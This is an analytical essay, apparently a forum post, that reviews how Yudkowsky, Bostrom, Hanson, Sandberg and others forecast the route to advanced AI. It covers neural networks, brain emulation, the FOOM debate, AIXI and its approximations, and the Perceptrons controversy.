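3. The pattern looks convincing only if there are exactly two options, and there are very many. Bayesian networks are parallel and probabilistic, like neural networks, yet one can prove them correct from the axioms of probability. A robot Yudkowsky had seen learned to run in about a minute using some twenty artificial neurons, each with its own equation, and its builders knew exactly how it worked.
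4. A failure does not reveal its own cause. If you unplug a computer it stops working, but that is no reason to think a better computer would do without a processor or a fan.
5. Resembling the brain in one respect does not bring the brain's other properties. A network may be parallel and interconnected and still lack whatever makes brains intelligent.

He adds that, in his own opinion, GOFAI would not produce general intelligence even on a computer "the size of the moon". He says this follows from his view of intelligence, not from GOFAI's record. He also judges that backpropagation turns out to "work well in real life on a wide class of tractable problems".

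### Does the argument hold?

Logically, it does. The failure of logic-based AI implies nothing about neural networks, because both approaches could have failed. Step 5 is sound in the same way.

But Yudkowsky goes further and writes that his verdict on GOFAI does not follow, "even as suggestive evidence", from the failure of a thousand systems written in the logic language Prolog. That can't be right in general if one accepts Bayes' rule, as he does. Suppose an observer starts with 40% on logic, 10% on networks and 50% on everything else, and thinks that decades of failure had a 30% chance if logic was the right route and a 90% chance if it wasn't. After the failures, logic drops to about 18% and networks rise to about 14%. So the enthusiasts did have some evidence for networks, but far less than they thought, because most of the probability that logic loses goes to routes other than networks.

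Yudkowsky replied that networks had also been failing for thirty years. If the observer treats that record as equally damaging, the probability that networks were the right route falls to 5%. If the observer thinks networks had hardly had a fair trial, so that failure was 80% likely even if they were the right route, the probability is about 12%. The result therefore depends mainly on how thoroughly people had tested each approach, which the post doesn't discuss. The post's own history suggests that this mattered, because the lack of one simple method had held networks back for seventeen years. Their record before 1974 therefore revealed little about their potential, and in 2008 they might again have been missing only an ingredient or two, such as faster computers or more data.

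The brain is similar evidence. It shows that a large network of fairly simple units, adjusted by experience, can be generally intelligent, and there is no comparable example for a database of hand-written rules. A commenter under the post made roughly this point. Yudkowsky answered elsewhere that a backpropagation network resembles a brain about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim, and that brains may owe their abilities to long selection rather than to being made of neurons. This doubt was reasonable, and it should have reduced the weight given to the analogy, but not to zero.

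Yudkowsky remarked that backpropagation worked on a wide class of problems, which was true of hardly any other method in AI, but he made little of it. Someone comparing the routes to AI would have wanted to know whether that class was growing, and on what kinds of problem. Yudkowsky was entitled to answer bad arguments for neural networks, but refuting them does not amount to assessing neural networks.

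### Two readings of the 2008 posts

Since the rise of large language models, people on LessWrong have argued over what these posts show. Some say that Yudkowsky expected neural networks to fail. They cite his comment under the November post, "I'm no fan of neurons", which he said might be clearer from his other posts. They also cite the voodoo doll, the chess aside, and his scorn for an idea that outsiders had treated as revolutionary for three decades ("Talk about your aging hippies"). They argue that nobody who foresaw the present would have written this way, and that the people who took hope from the comparison with the brain turned out to be right.

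His defenders say that he was mocking bad reasoning and left open whether networks would work. Their best quotation comes straight after his remark about thirty years of failure: "I don't think this particular raw fact licenses any conclusions in particular." They also stress that widening a 2008 network would not have been enough to produce today's systems, which needed new architectures and far more computing power. MinibearRex (2012) reposted the essay for LessWrong readers before the dispute began and passed on a neutral summary that described logical and connectionist AI as two designs out of many.

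The context of the "neurons" comment slightly supports the defenders' case. Yudkowsky was answering a commenter who posted as Marvin Minsky and accused him of falling for propaganda in favour of neural networks. The commenter complained that even networks with several layers could not tell whether a picture showed one connected object or two, unless the number of layers grew with the size of the image. Yudkowsky was therefore telling a fierce critic of networks that he did not favour them either. But he cited his other posts as confirmation, and they are hardly more favourable to networks. In *Neural Categories* he introduces a hopeful network-builder as someone "fairly naive" who has been reading excited popular science books.

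Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI risk shows that he did not think neural networks were useless. He describes neural networks and evolutionary programming as techniques that had "grown in power with the slow tweaking of decades", and objects that networks are opaque, so a user can't tell how they reach their decisions. His "nightmare scenario" was that a set of mature, public techniques could be combined to produce AI but not to build a Friendly one. He would have had no reason to fear this if he had thought networks could never contribute to general intelligence.

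The texts therefore rule out the strongest version of each reading. Yudkowsky never wrote in 2008 that neural networks could not work, though he readily wrote that about GOFAI. But he wasn't neutral about them either. All of these passages are consistent with giving networks a 5% chance of leading to AGI, but someone who gave them 50% is unlikely to have joked about them so often and written so little about their prospects. He later admitted that networks went further than he had expected, which fits a low estimate.

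Some defenders suggest that Yudkowsky might have kept quiet about promising methods for safety reasons. He could still have published a coded prediction to reveal later, but no such prediction has come to light, so he can't get credit for one.

### MIRI's agenda of 2014

In MIRI's 2014 technical research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein chose problems about idealised reasoners. They asked how an agent should model a world that contains it, make decisions, reason about mathematical claims it can't yet prove, and trust a successor more intelligent than itself. They also wanted agents to accept correction and learn human values.

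None of these problems requires the agent to be built from logic or explicit probabilities, and a neural network might face them too. The agenda is therefore poor evidence that MIRI expected some other route. It does suggest that MIRI wasn't planning around neural networks two years after the 2012 image-recognition result. MIRI published a separate agenda for advanced machine learning in 2016.

### Placing the forecasts on the four levels

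Between 1998 and 2002, Yudkowsky reached the first level, the view that AI will mostly learn what it knows. In 1998 he wanted programmers to write an AI's thinking by hand, but by 2002 he wanted the AI to learn concepts on top of hand-written senses. He therefore gets most, but not all, of the credit for this level.

In 1998 Yudkowsky rejected the second-level claim, that the learner will be a neural network. In 2002 he accepted that networks could play a supporting role in the early stages of a larger system. In 2008 he made no forecast about them, though he was evidently unenthusiastic.

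The third level, end-to-end training at very large scale, conflicted with Yudkowsky's whole 2002 theory, in which programmers design the subsystems and no single general method can replace them. He also suggested redesigning mental processes to suit fast serial processors, since the brain is parallel partly because its neurons are slow. Deep learning instead moved to parallel chips. By 2006 he had withdrawn some of the reasoning behind these views, but he did not replace it with a forecast of large-scale training.

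He came closest to the fourth level, training by text prediction, in two passages about other subjects. In the November post he mentioned that Google had built an Arabic translator from a huge body of text, although nobody on the team spoke Arabic. He treated this as another example of a method that fits neither camp, and noted that its algorithms were roughly Bayesian. He showed little interest in the amount of text, which now looks like the important part.

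The other is the 2006 exchange with Baum, who thought that language explained most of the gap between humans and apes because it let people pass on and improve ways of thinking. Yudkowsky agreed that much of our mental software might be cultural, but held that "the true power" lies in the brain's inherited machinery. He compared words to instructions for pulling levers on a machine that people did not build, and said that carving those instructions on a rock achieves nothing. On that view, a large library records how people use their minds but does not contain the mind itself, so there was little reason to expect a machine to acquire general abilities by learning to predict the library's contents.

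## What Bostrom, Hanson, Sandberg and others wrote

Six weeks after Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that people would have to program thought by hand, Nick Bostrom finished revising *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). The paper argued that machines far cleverer than any human might arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century, and it recommended software that learns much as the brain does. Hanson and Sandberg both commented on the paper. Hanson had already written about a third route, copying particular brains, which Sandberg later helped to plan in detail.

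### Bostrom's brain-like learner

Bostrom discussed Cyc only briefly. Its staff had "spoon-fed" it facts for over a decade, and he doubted that this approach would persuade anyone sceptical about superintelligence. He preferred methods that need less human input. He thought a machine with enough computing power and the right program could learn as a child does, from the adults and objects around it.

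The machine would need senses, learning rules and a suitable initial structure. Senses were easy, because cameras, microphones and robot limbs already existed, but learning rules were harder. Backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, but Bostrom wrote that it "doesn't scale well", because training time rises steeply with size. It also requires an error signal for every output, and he did not see where that feedback would come from outside a few specialised tasks. He had more hope for Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connection between two neurons that are active together. In its simplest form, the connection changes by Δw = ηxy, where x and y are the two activities and η is again the step size. This rule needs no error signal, though he thought builders would have to add learning from reward. He guessed that the brain might use as few as two or three learning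 rules and that neuroscientists were close to identifying them.

Bostrom worried more about the brain's initial structure. If every mental ability depends on its own intricate inborn circuit, engineers would have to copy an enormous amount of detail. He thought this unlikely because the cortex is so adaptable. When researchers rerouted visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. The layers and connections of the cortex are also much the same from region to region, and even across species. Human intelligence also outgrew that of other apes too quickly for evolution to have encoded much specific content in the new brain tissue. Bostrom concluded that engineers might need little neuroscience, and made "a wild guess" that they would have it by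 about 2012. Yudkowsky's 2002 theory instead included many designed subsystems, which suggested that a mind needs a lot of initial structure.

Bostrom was right that simplified neurons and a few general learning rules could achieve a lot, but he doubted backpropagation, the rule that succeeded. Text prediction later removed much of the difficulty he saw in providing feedback, because the text supplies the correct answers and nobody has to label it. A network that has read "the cat sat on the" assigns a probability p to every word in its vocabulary. The error is then p − 1 for the word that actually comes next and p for each of the others. On scaling, Bostrom blamed the stagnation of AI in the 1970s and 1980s on computers no more powerful than an insect's brain, but he did not consider whether slow computers were also holding back backpropagation.

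His explanation of that stagnation also suggests that neural networks had not yet been fairly tested, although he made the point about AI in general.

Bostrom added postscripts to the 1998 paper until 2008. In 2005 he reported no dramatic breakthrough in general AI, and in March 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. He explained that he had outlined "the case for" an early arrival without denying that there was a case against it. His 2008 note does not include the deep belief networks that had revived interest in many-layered learning in 2006. The 1998 paper reaches the second level of specificity, a neural network, as a promising possibility. It partly reaches the third, since Bostrom wanted brain-scale computing but allowed that people might have to hand-code much of the structure. He expected the network to learn from sights, sounds and touch, and did not mention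 predicting text.

### Copying a brain

In his 2005 postscript, Bostrom called mind uploading "an extreme version of the bottom-up method". *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out what uploading would require, drawing on a two-day workshop at Oxford in May 2007.

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). Suppose a system's state x changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is its input, and the system produces an output g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if, starting from a matching state, it gives the same outputs for the same inputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if its internal rule is also the same, apart from a relabelling of states. A program that only imitated a person's conversation would be a simulation, because an emulation has to produce its replies in the way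 that person's brain does.

The work has three stages:

1. **Scanning.** Technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into thin pieces and image each one. The workshop's consensus was that this needs a resolution of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Electron microscopes seemed to be the only instruments able to show the connections, but they reveal little about a connection's chemical state.
2. **Translation.** Software corrects distortions in the images, traces each cell from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the junctions between neurons. It then estimates how each part responds to signals and stores the results in a database.
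3. **Simulation.** A computer runs the model, along with a simulated body and surroundings.

The builders of a brain emulation would have to know only what each small part of the brain does and how it affects its neighbours. But emulation would also require what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that there is a level of detail at which the brain's behaviour can be predicted without tracking finer processes. Computers have this property, since one can predict what a program does without following individual electrons, but turbulent fluids do not. If the brain also lacked it at every useful scale, emulation would fail.

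They list eleven levels of detail, from a few large modules down to quantum mechanics, and most workshop participants thought the right level was between the fourth and the sixth. For levels 3 to 10 they estimated the computing power needed to run a human brain at normal speed, and the first year in which $1 million would buy it if price trends continued. Their figures for the three levels that the workshop favoured were:

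| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Year, on supercomputer trend | Year, on ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Firing of each neuron and state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | The above, plus currents, voltages and ion channels | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | The above, plus concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |

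The level 5 figure assumes 10¹⁵ small compartments of cells, each needing about 1,000 operations per step, with 10,000 steps a second. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if that level is enough, human emulations should be possible before the middle of the century. The faster trend was too optimistic. In 2022, Frontier became the first supercomputer confirmed to reach 10¹⁸ operations a second on the standard test, and it cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

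Computing also had the strongest commercial support of any part of the plan, because gamers and businesses pay for faster processors, whereas hardly anyone outside neuroscience pays for automated brain slicing. The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how much the other stages matter. Researchers had mapped the wiring of its 302 neurons by 1986, but in 2008 they still lacked detailed measurements of the neurons' electrical behavior. A much later post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, still divides the problem into scanning the brain and "functionalization", roughly working out how the scanned parts behave.

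Sandberg and Bostrom said that AI might overtake emulation, and did not predict that emulation would come first. They argued that emulation had a well-defined goal, which people might reach by extending existing technology, while AI researchers had no clear measure of how far they were from success. That is a good reason to make a roadmap, but a weaker reason to expect emulation to arrive early, because a goal can be very far away even if progress towards it is easy to measure.

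### Why Hanson expected emulations first

The idea that brain emulation might come before AI designed from scratch came from Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, published in the Extropians' magazine, Extropy. The paper starts from the possibility that designing intelligence from scratch is one of the hardest tasks people will ever face. Computers might then match the brain's power long before anyone can write software to match its abilities. But a programmer can "port" software to a new machine without understanding it, so long as they understand the language it is written in. Hanson treated the brain as working software whose "language" is the behaviour of small units such as synapses and cells. He thought that a good enough model of each unit must exist, though it might be hard to find.

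In November 2008, during his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson wrote that most veteran AI researchers thought direct programming was many decades from success. Trend projections suggested two to six decades for brain emulation, so he guessed that emulation would come first. He described his disagreement with Yudkowsky on this point as modest.

In *The Age of Em*, a talk on a world run by brain emulations, Hanson reports asking researchers with at least 20 years in AI how far their field had moved towards human-level ability in that time. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way, and had noticed no acceleration. At that rate, reaching human-level ability would take 200 to 400 years in total.

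The estimate holds only if progress continues at the same pace and researchers can judge what fraction of the work is done without knowing how much there is in total. Hanson also treated the two routes unequally. For emulation he projected trends that included cheaper computing, while for AI he extrapolated from the impressions of people who had spent most of their careers on slow machines. Anyone who could buy a computer able to run a brain emulation could also use it to train a very large neural network.

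Hanson's point about porting also applies to training. Copying a brain is attractive mainly because engineers would get capable software without knowing how it works. Training also makes this possible, since the people who train a language model do not design the circuits it uses to do arithmetic or translate French. Hanson saw that a lack of understanding need not stop progress, but he considered this an advantage of emulation over AI.

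### Insight or content?

Hanson and Yudkowsky mainly argued about whether a single AI could suddenly become far more capable than the rest of the world. Hanson put the probability that a hand-coded system would do so below 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Their answers depended on what they thought made a mind capable. Yudkowsky emphasised a few deep insights into its design, whereas Hanson emphasised a large stock of knowledge and many small improvements.

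Yudkowsky used "insight" to mean knowledge that makes a wide range of problems much easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA and have similar gross brain anatomy, yet only humans build rockets. He took this as weak evidence that a few final changes to a mind's design can produce a huge gain. He also guessed that a mind roughly as formidable as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps one from 1996, though he called this "a very rough eyeball estimate".

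Hanson answered with the example of Douglas Engelbart. In the 1960s Engelbart saw that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but they did not race ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought this was because a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. In 2010 he compared a mind to a city. He argued that nobody expects a genius to discover a theory of cities and build a city that is suddenly worth many times more than New York, because a city works by getting many interdependent details right.

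Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about Cyc. Its founder, Lenat, had concluded from his earlier program Eurisko that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He wanted people to enter knowledge by hand until the system could ask questions, read and learn for itself. Hanson found this plausible and admired how much knowledge Cyc had collected. Yudkowsky called nearly all of it fake knowledge. He proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a random string and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before. He thought Cyc might still count and check simple logic, but would know nothing about the real world. Hanson objected that replacing all the words a person hears and speaks with random ones would ruin their conversation too, even though conversation is a real ability.

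Language models show that Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. A language model receives words as arbitrary numbers, and it would learn just as well if its makers shuffled those numbers consistently before training. It learns what "Paris" means from how people use the word across a vast amount of text, whereas much of what Cyc seemed to know came from the English labels that its human readers understood. But Hanson had also suggested that answering encyclopedia questions "might be the best weak ability to pursue" on the way to stronger ones, and this was closer to the eventual path than anything in Yudkowsky's replies. Hanson wrongly supposed that people would have to enter the knowledge first.

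By 2011 Hanson had shifted his emphasis. In a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score both men's predictions, he wrote that AI succeeds "when hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously". He expected superintelligences to owe their abilities mainly to vast content and computing. His description fits the decade after 2012 very well, though he did not say that the old method would be a neural network.

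Yudkowsky scores better on Cyc and on AI arriving before emulations, while Hanson scores better on the importance of computing power and on whether AI projects would converge on similar designs and share what their systems had learned. Yudkowsky had argued that two AIs that each formed a concept of an apple would in effect store it in different languages. Most leading systems now use the transformer, and developers routinely build on networks that other people trained. Some even average the weights of two models, though this works mainly when both started from the same trained network, so Yudkowsky's worry had some basis. Bostrom had foreseen the easier case of copying a whole network in 1998, when he noted that one AI could load another's "synaptic weight-matrix" and skip the training.

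*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that Hanson probably did a little better. A commenter objected that the post reads his predictions in ways he would not have accepted, and the result does depend heavily on which statements one counts. I can't say who did better on the route to advanced AI alone, because each man was right about a different part of it. The transformer is a short program that works for text, images and sound, which fits Yudkowsky's view that a few general ideas can achieve a lot. But it is of little use until somebody trains it with enormous amounts of data and computing, which fits Hanson's view. Hanson's comparison with cities fails here because gradient descent adjusts all of a network's weights together, so nobody has to plan how they fit, whereas a city planner can't redesign thousands of interdependent parts at once.

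Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky described that combination in 2008. When Hanson listed feasible approaches at the start of the debate, he named hand-coding and emulation, and Yudkowsky did not add trained networks in his reply.

### Surveys of the routes, 2008 to 2014

Several other writers did not commit to one method. Goertzel's OpenCog, which the Singularity Institute helped to fund at its start, rested on what he called "cognitive synergy", in which one component can help another that gets stuck. For example, if a logical search has too many possibilities to try, statistical patterns from past cases can suggest where to look. By 2012 his group was also connecting OpenCog to DeSTIN, a many-layered network for vision. He therefore gave deep learning a specific role, handling vision within a larger system that people would design.

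In "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers used brain emulation mainly to argue that human-level AI is possible. He reasoned that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the result would be an AI. He argued that getting from there to something far more intelligent requires a method people can extend. People could copy a brain perfectly without knowing how to build a better one, but if machine learning produced a human-level system, they could improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. So even somebody who expected emulation to arrive first had a reason to take machine learning seriously.

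Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both then at the Singularity Institute, wrote "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" in 2012. They thought the arrival of AI was too hard to forecast in detail, and listed developments that might speed it up, including better algorithms, faster hardware, progress in neuroscience and massive datasets. They observed that the greatest advances in speech recognition and translation had come from large collections of human-transcribed and human-translated words, more than from cleverer hand-coded programs. Yudkowsky had mentioned Google's Arabic translator in 2008 without dwelling on its data. His colleagues treated data as a separate cause of progress, but they did not infer that a general AI would learn mainly from text.

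Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considers five paths to superintelligence: AI, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement of human minds, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations of people. He thought that AI would probably succeed first, though by an uncertain route, and gave emulation some chance of being quicker. He argued that even rapid progress on emulation might favour AI, because engineers could borrow principles from a partly understood brain and build a "neuromorphic" AI before anyone completed a faithful copy. This is a good objection to Hanson, whose argument requires that neuroscientists learn enough to copy the brain without learning enough to build AI from its principles.

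According to the notes of the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, Bostrom's book says that by around the 1990s symbol manipulation had given way to newer methods such as neural networks and genetic algorithms, which were less brittle and could learn from experience. Bostrom wrote that a general system would need a capacity to learn as part of its core design from the start. But he presented networks as one of many techniques, and treated the perfect Bayesian agent as the ideal that such techniques approximate. He had been more specific in 1998, when there was much less evidence for networks.

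The table classifies each text by what it states. Emulation does not fit any of the four levels because an emulated brain starts with knowledge a person acquired.

| Author | Year | Favoured route | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | 1994 | Emulation, if AI design proves very hard | None |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Brain-like network that learns from its senses | Second, and part of the third |
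| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Emulation, as a feasible project | None |
| Hanson, in the debate with Yudkowsky | 2008 | Emulation, slightly ahead of hand-coded AI | None |
| Goertzel | 2008–2012 | Designed hybrid, later with a network for vision | First, and a supporting role for networks |
| Chalmers | 2010 | Several, with learning easier to extend than emulation | Part of the first |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon | 2012 | Several, sped up by data, algorithms and hardware | Part of the first |
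| Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* | 2014 | AI, possibly borrowing from the brain | First |

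## What theory said about the routes

Bostrom treated the perfect Bayesian agent as an ideal that practical methods approximate. By 2000 Marcus Hutter had turned that ideal into an equation, and mathematicians had been proving theorems about neural networks for decades. An observer between 2000 and 2014 could use both sets of results. Most of the results are about narrower questions than which kind of machine would become generally intelligent, but readers often drew conclusions about that from them anyway.

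### The AIXI equation

AIXI lives through numbered cycles. In each cycle it acts, then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well it is doing. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits its rule for choosing an action on one line. With braces to show what each operation ranges over, the rule is:

aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

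- aₖ, oₖ and rₖ are the action, observation and reward in the current cycle, k. The agent's last cycle is m.
- q is a computer program that might be generating everything the agent experiences.
- U, which appears in the condition on q, is a universal Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can run any program. The last sum includes only programs for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. In words, q must respond to the agent's actions with exactly those observations and rewards, including the ones already in the past.
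- ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's weight, 2^(−ℓ(q)).
- Σ adds up the possibilities, max assumes that the agent will choose the best action in each later cycle, and arg max returns the action that gives the highest total now.

Suppose only two programs fit everything the agent has seen, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so the agent assigns the shorter one a probability of 80% and the longer one 20%. The left button earns 1 point only if the shorter program describes the world, and the right button earns 3 points only if the longer one does. The expected reward is 0.8 for the left button and 0.6 for the right, so the agent presses left. The full equation does this for every program and every possible future up to cycle m.

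*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) restates a limit that Hutter proved on the errors made by the learning half of this rule. The squared errors in the agent's predicted probabilities, added up over its whole life, have an expected total of at most K ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the agent's true world. For a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the limit is 693. Being wrong by 0.1 about a yes-or-no observation adds 0.02 to the total, 0.01 for each possible answer, so on average the agent can make no more than about 35,000 errors of that size, however long it lives.

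This theory favoured learning over hand-written knowledge. AIXI starts with essentially no knowledge of its world and would have to learn vision and language from scratch. Its design does not use logic, and Hutter thinks early AI went wrong by concentrating on deduction. An observer who took AIXI seriously therefore had good reason to accept the first level of specificity, that AI will mostly learn. But the equation does not show how to build a learner with limited computing power.

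No computer can run AIXI. Hutter called this the theory's major drawback in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (April 2000). One reason is that the agent must search through infinitely many possible worlds, as *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) explains. Another is that some programs run forever without producing their next output, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. A computer could get closer to AIXI's choice by working longer, but it could never be sure it had found that choice.

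*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) defines a computable version of AIXI, called AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps. Its computing time is on the order of t·2^l. At l = 1,000, the length of a sentence or two of ordinary text, 2^l is about 10³⁰¹. The claim that AIXI was the most intelligent agent possible also turned out to be too strong. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter showed that an unlucky choice of the universal Turing machine U can make AIXI behave very badly.

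### A version that ran

Veness and his co-authors replaced both halves of the equation with something a workstation could compute. For learning, they used prediction suffix trees instead of the set of all programs. These trees predict the next bit from the bits just before it. Each tree sorts recent histories into cases and counts what followed each case. If a case has been followed by *a* zeros and *b* ones, the tree predicts a one with probability (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1). After seven zeros and three ones, that is 3.5/11, or about 32%.

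Nobody knows in advance which tree is right, so the program averages over all trees up to a maximum depth D and gives simpler trees more weight. There are roughly 2^(2^D) such trees, but a method called context tree weighting does the averaging in about D steps per bit. Like AIXI, the program uses a Bayesian mixture that gives simple explanations more weight, but over a much smaller set of explanations.

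Brute-force planning was also hopeless. In their Pac-Man game an action takes 2 bits and the response 24, so four cycles could unfold in up to 2¹⁰⁴ ways, about 2 × 10³¹. The program instead used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures (typically 500) and concentrates on the promising ones. In each imagined situation it tries the action with the highest score:

V/(m(β − α)) + C√(log T / Tₐ)

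V is the average total reward that the action has led to so far. The program divides it by m(β − α), where m is now the number of cycles it looks ahead and α and β are the lowest and highest possible rewards. T is the number of times the program has visited the situation, and Tₐ is the number of times it has tried the action. The second term therefore favours actions the program has rarely tried, and C sets how strongly it does so.

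Veness and colleagues tested the program on nine small problems. It approached the best possible performance on eight of them, and it matched or beat two rival learning programs on every problem where they were compared. But it needed half a million moves of practice to play noughts and crosses well against an opponent who moved at random, and five million cycles to master a poker game with three cards.

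Pac-Man, the hardest test, had a 17-by-17 maze, four ghosts and about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The program received only 16 bits of information about the current state: 4 for the walls next to it, 4 for ghosts in its line of sight, 7 for food it could smell or see, and 1 for whether it was under the effect of a power pill. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. Its play improved with more experience and with more search.

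Approximating AIXI looked like a real path to general AI. In 2006 researchers could do it directly only in tiny games where each player had two choices, but within a few years a program based on the same theory had learned a simplified Pac-Man. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) called the results of such approximations promising. Hutter noted in 2012 that there were hundreds of other arcade games from the 1980s. He wrote that it "would be sensational if a single algorithm could learn them all" by trial and error, and thought a variant of the Pac-Man program could probably do it.

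The obstacle was the size of the observations. In Pac-Man the program based its predictions on at most the last 96 bits, less than four cycles. One frame of an Atari game has 160 × 210 pixels of 7 bits each, or 235,200 bits, so 96 bits would cover fewer than 14 pixels. Veness and colleagues warned that it would be unrealistic to expect the program to cope with real images or sound.

In *Compress and Control*, Veness, Bellemare and colleagues (2014) tried planning with a more advanced context-tree model, adapted to Atari screens. Their best planning agent never scored above −14 in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, and did no better than chance in two other games, probably because small errors in an imagined future add up. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time has less than a 2% chance of getting 80 steps right in a row, which is only about five seconds of play. The same model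 learned to play Pong almost perfectly when the researchers used it to estimate the value of actions without imagining futures. By then a neural network at DeepMind had learned several Atari games from the screen, and Legg had turned to neuroscience for ideas about a practical design.

The theory also led to a contest that came close to the fourth level, training by text prediction. In 2006 Hutter offered a prize for compressing a large sample of Wikipedia. A program that gives the next character probability p can store that character in about −log₂ p bits, so better prediction means a smaller file. Hutter argued that the ultimate compressor would have to "understand" all human knowledge. Language models learn by reducing the same quantity. But the size of the decompression program counted toward the total, and the sample was only 100 megabytes. A network with a billion weights, at two bytes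 each, would have been 20 times larger than the text. The contest therefore encouraged entrants to think about predicting text but gave them no reason to build a very large network.

### Coherence arguments

The case for Bayesian agents also rests on coherence arguments, which show that an agent whose beliefs or choices break certain rules can be led into a certain loss. Suppose someone thinks that rain tomorrow is 60% likely and also that no rain is 60% likely. They would pay 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60 pence for one worth £1 if it doesn't. They would spend £1.20 and get back £1 whatever the weather. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed this idea in the 1920s and 1930s and showed that people can avoid such losses only if their degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

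In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a similar result for choices. If an agent's preferences satisfy a few axioms, such as never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, Σ pᵢu(xᵢ), where outcome xᵢ has probability pᵢ and value u(xᵢ). AIXI draws on this tradition. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) traces the planning half of AIXI to von Neumann and the mathematician Richard Bellman, and *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) derives AIXI's prediction method from four general principles.

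The words "as if" are important because these theorems constrain what an agent does, not what goes on inside it. A clerk who looked up the best action for every situation in a huge printed table would behave as coherently as a perfect Bayesian without ever calculating a probability. Veness and colleagues compare AIXI to the minimax principle in games, which defines best play given unlimited computation. Chess programmers use that principle as a guide, but nobody can build a chess computer that works through the whole game.

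Theory also gave reasons to doubt that engineers could build the Bayesian ideal directly. Fifty yes-or-no facts can combine in 2⁵⁰ ways, or about a million billion. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast in every case. Approximations can work well, but a neural network can also be an approximation. In 1991 Michael Richard and Richard Lippmann showed that networks trained in standard ways to classify examples estimate Bayesian probabilities, if they have enough data and are flexible enough. Someone could therefore have fully accepted the Bayesian ideal and still bet on neural networks.

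Coherence arguments are more useful for thinking about how a finished AI might behave. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to remove inconsistencies from their own choices. If he is right, studying ideal agents could be useful whatever the route. But because his argument applies to any design, it can't show which one will arrive first.

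### What *Perceptrons* proved

Theory about neural networks had a bad reputation largely because of *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Minsky and Seymour Papert. The book analyses networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. Its best-known example is "exclusive or" (XOR), the task of outputting yes when exactly one of two inputs is on.

A single threshold unit cannot compute exclusive-or. Suppose it fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ. It must not fire when both inputs are 0, so θ ≥ 0. It must fire when only one of them is 1, so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ, so the unit also fires when both inputs are 1, when it should not.

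A second layer solves the problem. One hidden unit fires if at least one input is on, another fires if both are, and the output unit fires only if the first hidden unit does and the second doesn't. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of such units can compute any logical function, but in 1969 researchers lacked a good way to train several layers.

Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, writes that people read the book as proof that neural networks were dead as models of the mind, though it had shown much less. He admits that some hostility lay behind the work and that the book misleadingly suggested single-layer networks were the heart of the subject. He also notes that more than half of it is about surprising things such networks can do. Papert (1991) told teachers in his *Keynote Address, NECC June 1991* that another community saw him as "a kind of villain".

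He remained sceptical about the revival of neural networks in the 1980s. One small network had needed 2,232 training repetitions to learn XOR, and he thought researchers should ask which tasks a network learns quickly and why. For example, a small single-layer network can tell triangles from squares, but it has to be very large to tell whether a figure is in one piece. Forecasters would have benefited from following this advice and tracking which tasks networks were becoming able to learn.

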